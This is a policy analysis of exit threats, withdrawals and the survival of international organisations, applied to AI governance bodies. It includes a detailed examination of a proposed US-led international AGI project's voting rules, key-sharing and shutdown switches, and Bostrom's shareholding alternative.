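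Some also objected to how the negotiations worked. CEPII, a French economic research institute, notes that developing countries had complained since 1999 about small closed meetings that most of them could not attend. They now objected to the power of committee chairs and to how few developing countries could attend the "mini-ministerial" meetings between full conferences.

In 2001, at the Doha conference that began a new round of trade talks, ministers had agreed to start negotiating on the Singapore issues after Cancún, but only if there was an explicit consensus on how to conduct the negotiations. Any member could therefore block them.

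A small country that objects alone may face pressure from its trading partners. Suppose that blocking a topic is worth 5 to each of 20 countries, and a rich opponent can impose at most 40 in total losses by cutting aid or trade benefits. A country that objects alone gains 5 but risks losing 40. If all 20 object and the opponent spreads the losses evenly, each loses only 2. Objecting remains worthwhile as long as at least nine countries do it. The opponent would therefore do better to pressure or reward a few wavering members than to punish everyone equally, and the coalition needs to keep those members from leaving.

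Several coalitions took part at Cancún. Brazil, China, India and South Africa belonged to the G20, a farm-trade group unrelated to the club of large economies with the same name. The group wanted to end farm export subsidies and limit direct payments to farmers. By the end of the meeting, Egypt, Indonesia and Nigeria had joined, and its members represented well over half the world's population, according to Global Policy Forum. Another alliance, of 33 countries, wanted to protect products that mattered to poor farmers. African countries and other poor states led the resistance to the Singapore issues.

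During the conference, the EU offered to drop some of the four new topics. African delegations still refused to negotiate on any of them, and South Korea refused to drop any. The chair, Mexico's foreign minister Luis Ernesto Derbez, then closed the conference. The objecting delegations had exerted pressure mainly by refusing to join a consensus, though people often call the episode a walkout.

Narlikar and Tussie (2004), in *The G20 at the Cancun Ministerial*, attribute much of the developing countries' influence to these coalitions. The coalitions held together even though some members exported farm products and others wanted to protect their farmers from imports. But Narlikar and Tussie point out that they left without an agreement that met even some of their demands. Firmness helps a coalition resist pressure, but it can also make a partial offer hard to accept, because each part of the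 offer matters to different members.

### What the WTO dropped in July 2004

Rich countries risked losing the whole round of trade talks, which they wanted partly to open foreign markets to their industries and services. But they still had existing WTO rules and could make separate deals. Soon after Cancún, Robert Zoellick, the US trade representative, announced that the United States would pursue agreements with countries willing to negotiate. Most poor countries had worse alternatives, particularly on farm subsidies, which rich countries rarely limit in separate trade deals.

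By mid-2004 much of the dispute was over what it meant to "drop" a topic. The EU would leave investment, competition and government purchasing out of the current round but wanted to keep them at the WTO in some form. Third World Network, an advocacy group that opposed the new topics, reports that several developing countries would discuss customs procedures only if the WTO dropped the other three entirely.

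Scoop's *Round-the-clock meetings produce 'historic' breakthrough* (2004) reports that all 147 WTO members approved a package after two weeks of negotiations, which ended with a session of almost 24 hours. Under the package, there would be "no work towards negotiations" on the three topics within the WTO during the Doha round, but negotiations on customs procedures would go ahead. Third World Network called the result a significant gain, but warned that the wording might still allow discussions and would let the topics return after the round.

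The protesters got much less on agriculture. Rich countries accepted that farm export subsidies should end, but *WTO's approved plans* (L'Express, 2004) notes that they left the timetable for later. West African cotton producers did not get the compensation they had requested for losses caused by subsidies elsewhere. Third World Network (2004) thought the draft served rich countries' needs better than those of poor ones.

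The WTO did not agree to abolish farm export subsidies until 2015, eleven years after accepting the principle. Members concluded an agreement on customs procedures in 2013 but never completed the Doha round as a whole. Cancún was not the only cause, since governments continued to disagree about farm trade and industrial tariffs long after they had dropped the three topics.

The coalitions had more effect on who took part in later negotiations. Brazil and India joined the United States, the EU and Australia in a small group that prepared much of the 2004 compromise on agriculture. Patel (2007) finds that the growing number of developing-country coalitions significantly changed how the WTO operated. But most poor countries still did not attend the smallest meetings and depended on larger members or coalition leaders to represent them.

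### Why the protesters won different things

France, North Korea and the Cancún coalitions all had something others wanted, but only France was essential to the body's ordinary work. A common market without France would have been far smaller, and its farm policy would have made little sense. The WTO could apply its existing rules while developing countries blocked new ones. North Korea had leverage because of the danger it posed outside the treaty. A small state with no nuclear programme would probably have gained little by giving the same notice of withdrawal.

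| | France | North Korea | Cancún coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What others needed | Participation in the common market | Restraint on its nuclear programme | Consent to new trade rules |
| Support during the protest | None among the other five | No other state gave notice | Dozens of countries |
| Main gain | Unanimity on listed farm questions | Direct talks, oil and delayed inspections | Three topics removed from the round |
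| Main demand not met | An agreed veto on all vital interests | Completed reactors and normal relations | A dated end to farm export subsidies |

Support from others mattered most at the WTO, where many members had a formal veto but might not have dared to use it alone. It mattered less to North Korea, because one more nuclear-armed state was enough to worry the United States. Other states joining North Korea might even have weakened its position, since the United States could not have offered reactors to all of them. France's isolation helped the other five members refuse a general veto, because they could jointly make a limited offer without worrying that one of them would accept the full French demand.

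The protesters did better when the others could grant a demand by not doing something. WTO members could drop three topics from an agenda in one decision, but cutting farm subsidies required changes to laws and budgets in the countries that paid them. The Cancún coalitions had what Coleman called the power to prevent action, and much less power to initiate it. France similarly found it easier to persuade the others not to vote on certain farm questions than to reduce the Commission's powers.

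The IAEA could not easily waive the rule from which North Korea wanted relief, because other members might have demanded the same treatment. The United States could instead offer benefits from outside the treaty, such as oil and security assurances. This avoided changing the NPT for everyone, but the arrangement depended on American policy and on money from a few governments. The treaty's other members had no vote on the bargain, although it delayed inspections that protected them too.

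None of the three compromises fully resolved the original disagreement. EEC governments could work with an ambiguous text because they met constantly and shared many other interests. North Korea had only suspended its withdrawal in 1993, and it used this ten years later to leave at a day's notice. In 2017 a large group of WTO members began talks outside the Doha round on making investment easier. They avoided some of the subjects that had caused the most opposition before Cancún, but adding the resulting agreement to the WTO's rules again required consensus, and India and South Africa blocked it in 2024.

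## What studies of many organisations show about exit and survival

France, North Korea and the Cancún coalitions became famous partly because such confrontations are rare. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) records 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide. About half of the states that left later returned. Organisations cease to exist far more often than these departures could explain, and many that survive do very little.

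### How often states leave

Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, two political scientists, built their dataset of withdrawals mostly from news reports, with help from archives and organisations' own staff. It covers 198 countries and 534 organisations, and records 101 suspensions as well. As they explain on Good Authority, a political science website, it includes only organisations with at least three member states, a founding treaty and an independent secretariat. By 2022, 127 countries had withdrawn from at least one organisation, but only 90 organisations had lost a member this way.

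They find no rise in withdrawals over the past 10 to 15 years. President Trump announced in January 2026 that the United States would leave 66 international bodies, but only six meet their definition. Six would still be a lot for the United States, which had never left more than two organisations in one year. The list does not include the UN, where the United States has a veto, or the World Bank, where it has the largest vote.

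A state is more likely to leave an international organisation when its preferences have moved away from those of the other members, or when its power is declining relative to theirs. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that a declining state presses its demands now because it expects a worse bargain later, while a rising state can wait. Populist governments complain more about international organisations but do not leave them at a higher rate.

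Researchers disagree about whether organisations with more authority lose more members. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find no link between authority and withdrawal. Their earlier article, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), cites one study that found more withdrawals from organisations with more authority and another that found no relationship. The question matters for AI because a body able to inspect laboratories would have much more authority than any that exists now.

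### Threats, returns and costs

By some calculations, states carry out only about one in ten threats to withdraw. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas take this as a sign that states use exit to bargain. By their count, two thirds of actual withdrawals were also aimed at negotiating some change. In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs, and cancelled the withdrawal before the waiting period ended.

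A state that drops its threat to leave has not necessarily got what it wanted, because it may have been bluffing. When Trump threatened to leave NATO in 2018, other members sped up increases in military spending, but they had already agreed to these increases in 2014. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas write that exit alone rarely brings deep change.

The one-in-ten figure also depends on what counts as a threat. *International Organizations in Turbulent Times*, by Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi, counts more than 120 threats and more than 50 exits across 73 regional organisations between 1945 and 2022. If every exit had followed a separate threat, states would have carried out about four in ten threats. Some states probably left without threatening to first, which would lower that share. A count that includes every angry speech will contain many more empty threats.

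In separate case studies, Panke and colleagues looked at how regional organisations responded to threats and departures. The organisations often strengthened their institutions afterwards, though this depended on outside events and what the remaining members wanted. The studies were exploratory, so they show that an organisation can come out stronger but not how likely that is.

Estimates of how many departing states return range from 40 percent, in the 2024 article, to about half in the later work. Some return after the organisation has reformed, and others because their own politics have changed. The United States announced its departure from UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, in 1983 and returned in 2003 after the agency cut its budget and changed its hiring. It left again in 2018, returned in 2023, and is due to leave a third time at the end of 2026. South Africa returned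 to the Food and Agriculture Organization in 1993, as apartheid was ending, although the organisation had not reformed to win it back.

Leaving seems to hurt a state's reputation more than its economy. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, the chapter on costs in von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's 2025 book, links withdrawal to worse ratings of political risk and lower investor confidence. States that withdraw are also less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, and other states are less likely to sign treaties with them. The average economic losses were small. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas had expected this, partly because states choose to leave when they can afford it or have somewhere else to go.

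These penalties would probably do little to keep the leading AI states in a governance body. The United States, China and Britain have permanent seats on the Security Council, so they cannot lose an election to it. Investors might even welcome a departure that freed an American AI company from limits. The penalties would matter more to a smaller state that depends on foreign loans and occasional diplomatic appointments.

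### What counts as a dead organisation

Estimates of how many organisations die vary with the definition, the period and the kinds of organisation counted. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, a political scientist, counts many that ended because another body replaced them. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas leave out mergers and replacements, so they do not count the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which the WTO replaced in 1995, as dead. Julia Gray, who studies economic organisations, adds a category she calls zombies for those that still exist but achieve little.

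| Study | Organisations covered | What counts as the end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | 561 founded from 1815 to 2005 | The organisation ceased to exist, including through succession | 39% dead |
| Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas | 532, followed from 1909 to 2014 | Fewer than three members, no full meeting in ten years, or no secretariat | 26% dead |
| Gray | Economic organisations since 1950 | Essentially inactive | 10% dead, 38% zombies |

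In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni finds that organisations with large and varied memberships are more likely to survive. This is encouraging for the UN's approach to AI, but the causation could be reversed, since an organisation that lasts for decades has more time to attract members. She also finds that states often prefer creating a new organisation to reforming an old one. Her follow-up, *What Kills International Organizations?*, covers 1815 to 2016 and identifies outside shocks, such as the world wars, as a leading cause of death. Young and small organisations are especially vulnerable.

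Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra found in 2021 that organisations with large secretariats were less likely to die. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas attribute this to such organisations coping better with outside pressure. A big staff can look for new tasks, find money and defend the organisation to its members. But states also give bigger staffs to organisations they value, so some of these organisations might have lasted even with smaller staffs. Major organisations do sometimes die, though at a much lower rate than minor ones. In *The Death of Major International Organizations*, Dijkstra and Debre identify 21 that have died since 1815.

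### Whether a departure kills the organisation

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas tested whether withdrawals lead to death with a survival model, which estimates how an event changes the chance that an organisation dies in a given year if it has lasted until then. They compared organisations that had a withdrawal in the previous year with those that did not, and adjusted for region, size, purpose and the world wars. Their published coefficients convert into these relative risks:

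| Event in the previous year | Risk of death compared with no such event | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Any member announced withdrawal | 1.6 times | 0.4 to 6.4 |
| Each additional member that left | 1.3 times | 0.7 to 2.5 |
| A founding member left | 5.3 times | 1.4 to 20 |

The range in the top row is too wide to support the authors' conclusion that withdrawals in general do not make death more likely. It is consistent with a risk that falls by more than half and with one that rises sixfold. The estimates are this imprecise because few organisations both lost a member and died. Only 7 percent of the 136 deaths, or about ten, came after any withdrawal, so organisations usually die without one.

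The result for founders is stronger, but the risk is still low. About 0.7 percent of the organisations died in an average year, so even at five times that risk an organisation would have a 96 percent chance of surviving the next year. Founders may also leave because of problems that later end the organisation. Several founders left the Common Afro-Malagasy Economic Organization, a group of former French colonies, in the 1960s and 1970s because its members disagreed about its purpose and about relations with France. It died in 1985, probably because of the same disagreements.

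The study's most surprising finding is that organisations seem to survive longer after an economically powerful member leaves. Taken literally, the estimate implies that an organisation has almost no chance of dying in the year after such a departure, but an estimate that extreme usually means that the data contain no deaths in that year. Over a longer period, five of the 51 organisations that lost a powerful member did die.

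Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the remaining members may reform the organisation or unite once a difficult partner has left. They also find that organisations survive longer when the state that left returns. However, a state can only rejoin an organisation that still exists, so organisations with returning members will tend to have survived longer even if the return did not help them.

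Their best example of members uniting is the UN Industrial Development Organization. In 1995 the United States, which supplied a quarter of its budget, announced it would leave. The organisation cut staff and restructured, Britain and Germany decided to stay because of the reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money. But Britain left in 2012, and eight more states, including Denmark, had followed by 2017. Most withdrawals do not lead to others, but they are more likely to when a powerful state leaves.

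The International Bauxite Association was a group of countries that produced bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium. Australia announced its departure in 1991, and the remaining members soon decided to dissolve the association. Australia mined about 30 percent of the world's bauxite, and producers cannot manage a market if the largest of them is outside the agreement. An agency that gives technical advice can continue on a smaller budget when a member leaves.

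### Organisations that exist but do little

In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) finds that about 90 percent of the economic organisations she studied still exist, but only 52 percent are functioning by her measure. About four in ten of those that still exist are "zombies", meaning they are not functioning. She links an organisation's vitality to whether its secretariat can attract talented staff and carry out policy with some independence.

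Gray's categories do not fit every case. In a footnote, she notes that an organisation can stop working on its original subject and survive by taking on a different one. A body founded to limit dangerous AI might end up running training courses instead. Officials in the countries that received the training could reasonably call the body useful, although it would have failed at the job its founders gave it.

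The International Coffee Organization shows how misleading survival can be. When the United States considered leaving in 1986, observers thought the organisation could not function without it, because Americans bought a quarter of the coffee that the members' export quotas covered. The United States stayed until 1993, and the organisation survived its departure. But the members had given up export quotas in 1989, so by then the organisation no longer did the work for which American membership had seemed essential. The United States rejoined in 2005.

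An organisation can also decline while it is still active. *Are international organisations in decline?* (2022) uses a dictionary definition of decline as a gradual and continuous loss of strength, numbers, quality or value. Counting organisations' deaths will miss this, and so will counting withdrawals, since a member can stop paying or send junior officials without giving notice. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas acknowledge this gap in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2026), saying they would have liked to study how exits affect an organisation's legitimacy and how it adapts.

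### Voting rules and the selection problem

States seem to treat a veto and an easy exit as substitutes. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* reports that 41 percent of founding treaties that require unanimity contain an exit clause, compared with 57 percent of those that use majority voting with one vote per state. A government that can block any decision has less need to leave. WAICO fits this pattern because its members can be outvoted but may leave with a year's notice.

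Freie Universität Berlin's *Exit Threats in Regional International Organizations* (2025), which summarises a book by Panke and colleagues, reports from 123 threats that members with little influence also threaten to leave more often. The publisher's description of the book mentions members that cannot prevail under majority voting. States tend to keep unanimity for the subjects on which they disagree most, so a simple comparison between voting rules would give a distorted picture of whether unanimity keeps members in.

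Suppose unanimity adds 6 months to any decision. Under majority voting, an easy subject takes 12 months and a hard one takes 36. If states use majority voting for easy subjects and unanimity for hard ones, a researcher will see majority decisions take 12 months and unanimous ones take 42. The difference is 30 months, and the voting rule accounts for only 6 of them.

Comparing proposals within one organisation, as Golub and Ovádek did for the European Economic Community, reduces this problem but does not remove it. A rule change on the same subject would give better evidence if little else changed at the time, but governments usually change a rule because something else has changed.

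Records of threats have a similar weakness. Suppose governments make 100 threats in private, and 40 of them win a concession before any journalist hears of them. The other 60 become public, and 12 of those succeed. A dataset built from news reports would show a success rate of 20 percent, but the true rate is 52 percent. The error can also go the other way, because private threats that everyone ignored go unrecorded too. Any published success rate therefore describes only public threats, which may be the ones that private talks had failed to resolve.

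Dissatisfaction with voting shares may not appear in exit data. The IMF's members agreed in 2010 to shift votes towards China and other emerging economies, but Congress did not give the required American approval until December 2015. None of the emerging economies left the fund over the delay. China led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in January 2016, though China had other reasons to want its own bank. The three members that left the IMF during the Cold War did so for reasons unrelated to voting shares. Poland acted under Soviet pressure, Cuba had defaulted on its loans, and Indonesia was angry that Malaysia had won a seat on the UN Security Council.

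A full membership list therefore does not prove that members think a body's procedures are fair, as the case of Intelsat also suggested. To separate the effect of a fair procedure from the effect of a welcome result, a researcher would have to show people the same decision and vary only how the body reached it. Membership data cannot separate the two effects, because states that win more votes usually also get more of the decisions they want.

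### Which findings apply to AI bodies

Most current AI bodies fall outside these datasets. The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue are parts of the UN and have no separate membership that a state could give up. The summits and the network of institutes have no founding treaty, and the US–China dialogue has only two members. The Council of Europe convention is a treaty without an independent secretariat. Only WAICO would qualify, once it has three members and a working secretariat.

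The findings on age and size suggest that WAICO's early years will be its riskiest. If it starts with three members and one leaves, it will count as dead by the usual definition, even if the other two carry on. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas dropped two organisations from their study because a single departure can end a body that small. The finding about founders is harder to apply, because China counts all 38 signatories as founding members, and Togo's departure would not threaten the organisation the way China's would.

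The evidence that many withdrawals are bargaining moves probably applies to any AI body with a notice period. Most organisations require six months to a year's notice. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas advise the remaining members not to treat an announced departure as final. The other members of an AI body could use that time to look for a reform that most of them already want.

The finding that organisations survive the loss of a powerful member comes mostly from organisations that could keep doing useful work with less money, so it is a poor guide for a body that would limit the frontier AI its members build. Such a body is closer to the bauxite producers, because a large developer outside the agreement could keep building while the others held back.

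The high rate of return is not very reassuring for such a body either. The United States took 20 years to rejoin UNESCO after announcing its first departure, and South Africa stayed out of the Food and Agriculture Organization for nearly three decades. UNESCO could wait that long for a member, but a state that left an AI agreement to build a prohibited system might finish the system before its notice period ended.

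## The proposal to govern AGI on the Intelsat model

A state has less reason to leave an AI body and build alone if it already controls most of what the body builds. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a joint project on this basis. AGI here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. The United States would own 52 percent of the project, eight allies would share 15 percent, and all nine would stop training frontier AI outside it.

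*The International AGI Project Series* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, proposes an international AGI project modelled on Intelsat, where the United States began with a majority of the votes but needed some support from other members for certain listed decisions. It argues that such a project can bring most of its benefits even if other countries influence only a few decisions and the United States controls the rest. Forethought calls the proposal work in progress and does not plan to develop it further, but it has written a draft treaty that can be used to calculate who could make which decisions.

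### Members, buyers and outsiders

The founders would be the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence, and four countries that supply essential parts of chip production (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan would not be a founder, although its company TSMC makes chips that nobody else can currently replace. Forethought leaves Taiwan out to make Chinese participation more likely, but would let Taiwan buy in later.

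Other governments could buy another 23 percent, which the project would sell in stages to pay for successive training runs. Companies and individuals could buy some of this too, and would receive a share of the profits but no votes. The last 10 percent would go to countries "in good standing", half of it divided equally and half by population. To qualify, a country must not attack members or train very large models without permission. A qualifying country could also buy access to some of the project's models and trade in AI products, and members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would stop all AI-related trade with countries that did not qualify.

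If all 193 UN members qualified for the reserved tenth, each would get 0.026 percent of the project from the half split equally, and India would get about 0.9 percent more for its population. Only countries with more than 1 percent of the investment would sit on the board of governors, so India would have to buy a larger share to get a seat. New Zealand, a founder, might not have a seat either if the eight allies invested in proportion to the size of their economies.

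### Which decisions need allies

The draft treaty lists the major decisions that require two thirds of the votes. All other decisions need only a simple majority, so the first row below contains subjects not on the list.

| Rule | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | Budget, staff, size and timing of training runs, changes to the limit on outside training, permission to exceed it |
| Two thirds of votes | Which company builds the AI, limits on how models may behave, when to deploy a model or release its weights, who gets the intellectual property, excluding an applicant, whether an outsider is in good standing, safety policy, enforcement, treaty amendments |
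| Two thirds of founders | Decrypting the stored models |

Training outside the project is limited to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations per model. A member that wants to exceed this limit needs the project's approval and must accept checks that the model cannot automate AI research. This approval is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently grant it to an American company without anyone else's vote. Other founders would have good reason to add it.

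The limits on how models behave are meant to prevent, for example, an AI loyal to one country or person. This is probably the most valuable protection the allies would get, since such an AI could make the other rules irrelevant.

Under the main proposal, a major decision also needs the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The draft treaty omits this important condition.

### The voting calculation

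With 52 percent of the votes, the United States alone decides any matter that needs a simple majority. On these matters it has all the voting power as measured by the Banzhaf index, because no other member's vote can change the result.

For major decisions, suppose that countries hold all the equity, that all of it carries votes, and that there are four voters: the United States with 52, the other founders acting together with 15, the buyers with 23 and the countries in good standing with 10. Two thirds means 66.7 votes, so the United States needs 14.7 from others. Six combinations are large enough:

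- the United States and the other founders (67);
- the United States and the buyers (75);
- either of these pairs with the countries in good standing (77 and 85);
- the United States, the other founders and the buyers (90);
- all four (100).

The United States is critical in all six winning combinations, and the other founders and the buyers are critical in two each. The United States therefore has 60 percent of the ten critical votes, and the other two have 20 percent each. The countries in good standing are never critical, because every winning combination that includes them would also win without them.

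| | Equity | Power, simple majority | Power, two thirds of votes | Power, two thirds of votes and of founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| Eight other founders | 15% | 0 | 20% | 50% |
| Buyers | 23% | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows how much the founders' condition strengthens the eight allies. With it, they have a veto equal to the American one if they act together. Any four of them could also block a major decision, so the four chip-supplying countries could do so without Britain or Canada. Under the treaty text, the United States could instead get the 14.7 votes it needs from the buyers. If China bought 15 percent, it and the United States could amend the treaty even if every other founder objected.

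These figures also assume that countries own all of the 23 percent of equity that is for sale. If companies bought it instead, at most 77 percent of the equity would carry votes, and the United States, with 52 percent of the equity, would have at least 67.5 percent of the votes, enough for a two-thirds majority by itself. The same would be true before any of the 23 percent was sold, unless unsold equity counted towards the total. To prevent the United States from having two thirds alone, other countries would together need more than 26 percentage points of voting equity. The eight allies have 15, and it is unclear whether the reserved 10 carry votes.

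When the United States has two thirds alone, only the founders' condition gives anyone else a say. Under the condition, the United States needs at least five of the eight allies, which it can get in 93 ways. It is critical in all 93, and each ally is critical in 35. The total is 93 + (8 × 35) = 373, which gives the United States 25 percent of the power and each ally 9.4 percent. Without the condition, the United States has all the power. An ally should therefore care more about restoring the condition to the treaty than about increasing its equity. Even if the eight held 20 percent instead of 15, the United States would still have 72 percent of the founders' votes.

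### Keys and switches

The allies would also have some physical control. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and give each founder a part. Decrypting the weights would require six of the nine parts.

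Cryptographers can hide a secret number in a curve so that any six of nine founders can recover it together. When only two people are needed, the curve is a straight line, the secret is where the line crosses an axis, and each person knows a different point on the line. Two points determine a line, so any two people can find the secret, but one person alone learns nothing about it. Requiring six founders works the same way, using a curve that takes six points to determine.

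The number of founders needed to decrypt the weights or use the switches does not match the voting rules. Six allies could decrypt the weights without the United States, although they could never win a vote without it. If one founder could use the switches alone, New Zealand would have a stronger veto than any in the treaty. According to a footnote in the proposal, the United States might refuse this, and each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

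Splitting the weights protects stored copies better than models in use. A data centre normally has to decrypt a model's weights to run it, and whoever controls the building may then be able to copy them. The switches would work only if the United States could not remove them first. Both measures are meant to stop an American government from seizing the project once it has AGI, so they would have to work even with half the machines in the United States.

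### Forming a coalition first

Forethought suggests that a small group of democracies should agree among themselves before negotiating with the United States, as European governments did over Intelsat. The democracies could offer money, researchers and guaranteed supplies of chips. They could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or sell it to China, close their markets to American AI, stop their citizens from working on American projects, or build a rival project of their own.

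Suppliers can get more by negotiating together than separately. Suppose a project with four suppliers is worth 100, and the suppliers get nothing without a deal. If one refuses, the United States can still get 90 with the other three. That supplier's participation therefore adds 10, and under Nash's bargaining rule it gets half of that, or 5. Four suppliers that negotiate separately get 20 in total. If all four negotiate together and the United States can get only 40 without them, their participation adds 60 and they get 30.

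Suppliers gain from partnering because they could otherwise replace one another, so a supplier that nobody can replace needs partners less. The Dutch company ASML is such a supplier because it makes machines that advanced chip factories cannot do without. The Netherlands would therefore benefit mainly from having others to share the burden of American retaliation.

According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), even a cautious effort by Europe, Japan and South Korea to build their own capacity could lead Washington to restrict chip exports, tighten cloud contracts or use its security alliances to discourage them. American export rules also cover some foreign chipmaking equipment that contains American technology. Brookings notes that the United States needs these countries' lenses, memory chips and materials too, but advises them not to use this as a threat, because that would provoke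 the confrontation they want to avoid.

Most of the proposed founders have already joined Pax Silica, an alliance on chips and AI supply chains that the United States launched in December 2025 and leads. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Britain and Australia among its members. The EU joined in June 2026. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter warning that members could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Brookings thinks this wording is broad enough to cover groups that have nothing to do with China. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter, but a coalition formed to bargain with Washington would be an obvious target of such a warning.

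Some countries may prefer not to bargain at all. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends several strategies, including full alignment with one superpower, which it considers the most coherent choice for many middle powers because they would get guaranteed access, security and lower costs. But a government that has already committed itself has much less to offer when it wants a say in how the United States develops AGI.

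The allies' leverage would also shrink after they joined, because they would already have supplied money and equipment, and their researchers might have moved. In its earlier report on Intelsat, Forethought noted that the United States could stop depending on foreign suppliers if it built its own chip industry, or once it owned enough chips to develop AGI. The allies could still refuse new deliveries, switch off data centres on their own territory and, if the founders' condition survived, block major decisions. They should therefore get their main protections into the treaty before they deliver, and spread deliveries over time where they can.

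### Would the United States and its allies accept?

The argument for the United States to join is that it would largely control a monopoly that others helped pay for. Forethought projects that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If members invested in proportion to their equity, the eight allies would together contribute $150 billion and the United States $520 billion. Members would also have to cover the tenth of the equity reserved for outsiders who pay nothing.

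Cost-sharing looks less persuasive when private companies will spend so much. Brookings reports that five American firms expect to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure. The American government has also repeatedly rejected global governance of AI. Forethought accepts that many of its proposed threats look unlikely today, but argues that governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close and that whoever built it first could disempower everyone else. It thinks this belief would make a project more likely, but expects American leaders will probably see AI as closer to electricity or the internet.

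The argument for the allies is that a minority share is better than none. If the United States builds AGI alone, they will have no vote on how it behaves or when anyone can use it. This is a good reason to accept 15 percent of the votes with the founders' condition, but a weaker reason to accept the draft treaty, under which they would give up their own frontier programmes and might be unable to block anything.

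Countries outside the founding group have more reason to object. The nine founders have about 9 percent of the world's people but hold 67 percent of the equity, just enough to pass any major decision on their own. Forethought calls the arrangement "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only way to get meaningful international control. That defence depends on a guess about the lowest share the United States would accept, which nobody has tested in a negotiation.

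### Security, speed and China

A project with nine governments has more people who could leak its secrets. A commenter on the Intelsat report thought this might be enough to rule the idea out. Forethought replied that the project could limit membership, require strong security from its contractors and share only some information, whereas Intelsat gave its members all the technical data. Countries inside the project would also have less reason to build their own systems or publish them openly. These measures would help protect the model weights, but researchers could still remember methods and use them at home.

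The United States could make most decisions quickly because it would need nobody's permission. But deciding when to deploy a model counts as a major decision, which requires two thirds of the votes. AI companies now release models every few weeks, so the project could have to seek that majority for routine updates. One solution would be to require the vote only when a model's abilities pass a set level, though members would then have to agree on who measures them.

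Forethought assumes the United States would not accept China as a founder, so China could join only by buying a share. It would gain the right to buy advanced chips, which American rules now restrict, and excluding it would take two thirds of the votes. In return, it would have to stop its own frontier training or get permission for it from a body with an American majority. Even if China bought the entire 23 percent for sale, it could block a major decision only with the support of members holding about another 10 percent.

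If China refused to join, members would stop trading AI products with it, and China would probably keep developing AI. Brookings describes China's openly available models as close to the frontier and very cheap, so many countries could get AI without the project. The project would then lack the monopoly that the plan depends on. Without China, it might still be larger than any rival and have more time for safety work, but how much more would depend on the size of its lead.

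### One project with too much power

The most serious worry about a successful project is what its controllers could do with AGI. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that whoever governs the first AGI project decides what its systems should aim for. If those systems then improve themselves very quickly, the paper argues, the project could automate most of the economy, disarm other states and prevent rivals from catching up. It would then in effect be a world government, even if nobody had planned one.

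Forethought concludes that several democracies should share control, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. It wants votes fixed in advance, because a country able to create digital citizens could otherwise multiply its population to win elections. It does not think including the whole world would add much, because going from a hundred million people with a say to eight billion is only an 80-fold increase, compared with a hundred-million-fold increase in going from one ruler to a hundred million people.

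Those ratios measure the danger of dictatorship better than they measure fairness. More than seven billion people would have no say in a body that might govern them, and their interests could differ from those of rich democracies in predictable ways, such as over who receives the profits. Forethought partly addresses this by offering outsiders benefits and guarantees. But outsiders could not enforce the guarantees, and the founders would decide which countries were in good standing.

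The draft treaty is supposed to be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. Forethought argues that people will design better institutions later, with AGI to help them. However, if AGI improves as fast as that argument assumes, five years could be long enough for the United States to stop needing its partners. Intelsat's other members gained experience and alternatives before they renegotiated, but members of this project would have agreed not to build alternatives. The draft does not specify what happens if the deadline passes without an agreement.

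### Bostrom's alternative: shares in AI companies

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving AGI development to one or more companies and letting people and governments everywhere buy shares in them. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies and promise not to nationalise them, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares. A single foreign country might own up to 20 percent.

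Bostrom argues that this would be quicker than a new treaty because company law already exists, and that private investors could pay for it. If politicians and wealthy people in many countries owned shares, they would have a personal reason to oppose seizure of the company. Rival states might also race less hard if they expected some of the profits, although he accepts that this would not currently persuade them to stop. Foreign governments could regulate sales in their own markets, or seize data centres on their territory if the United States broke its promises.

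He also suggests a more flexible version of the switches. Several countries would each send a regular signed message to the data centres, which would stop work if too few arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, six countries would have to withhold theirs to halt the work.

Owning shares does not necessarily bring influence. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If a company sold a million one-vote shares to the public and gave its founders a thousand shares with 1,000 votes each, the founders would own 0.1 percent of the company and have half of the votes. Bostrom offers his vote numbers only as an illustration and wants both votes and profits to be widely distributed, but founders usually create special shares to keep control.

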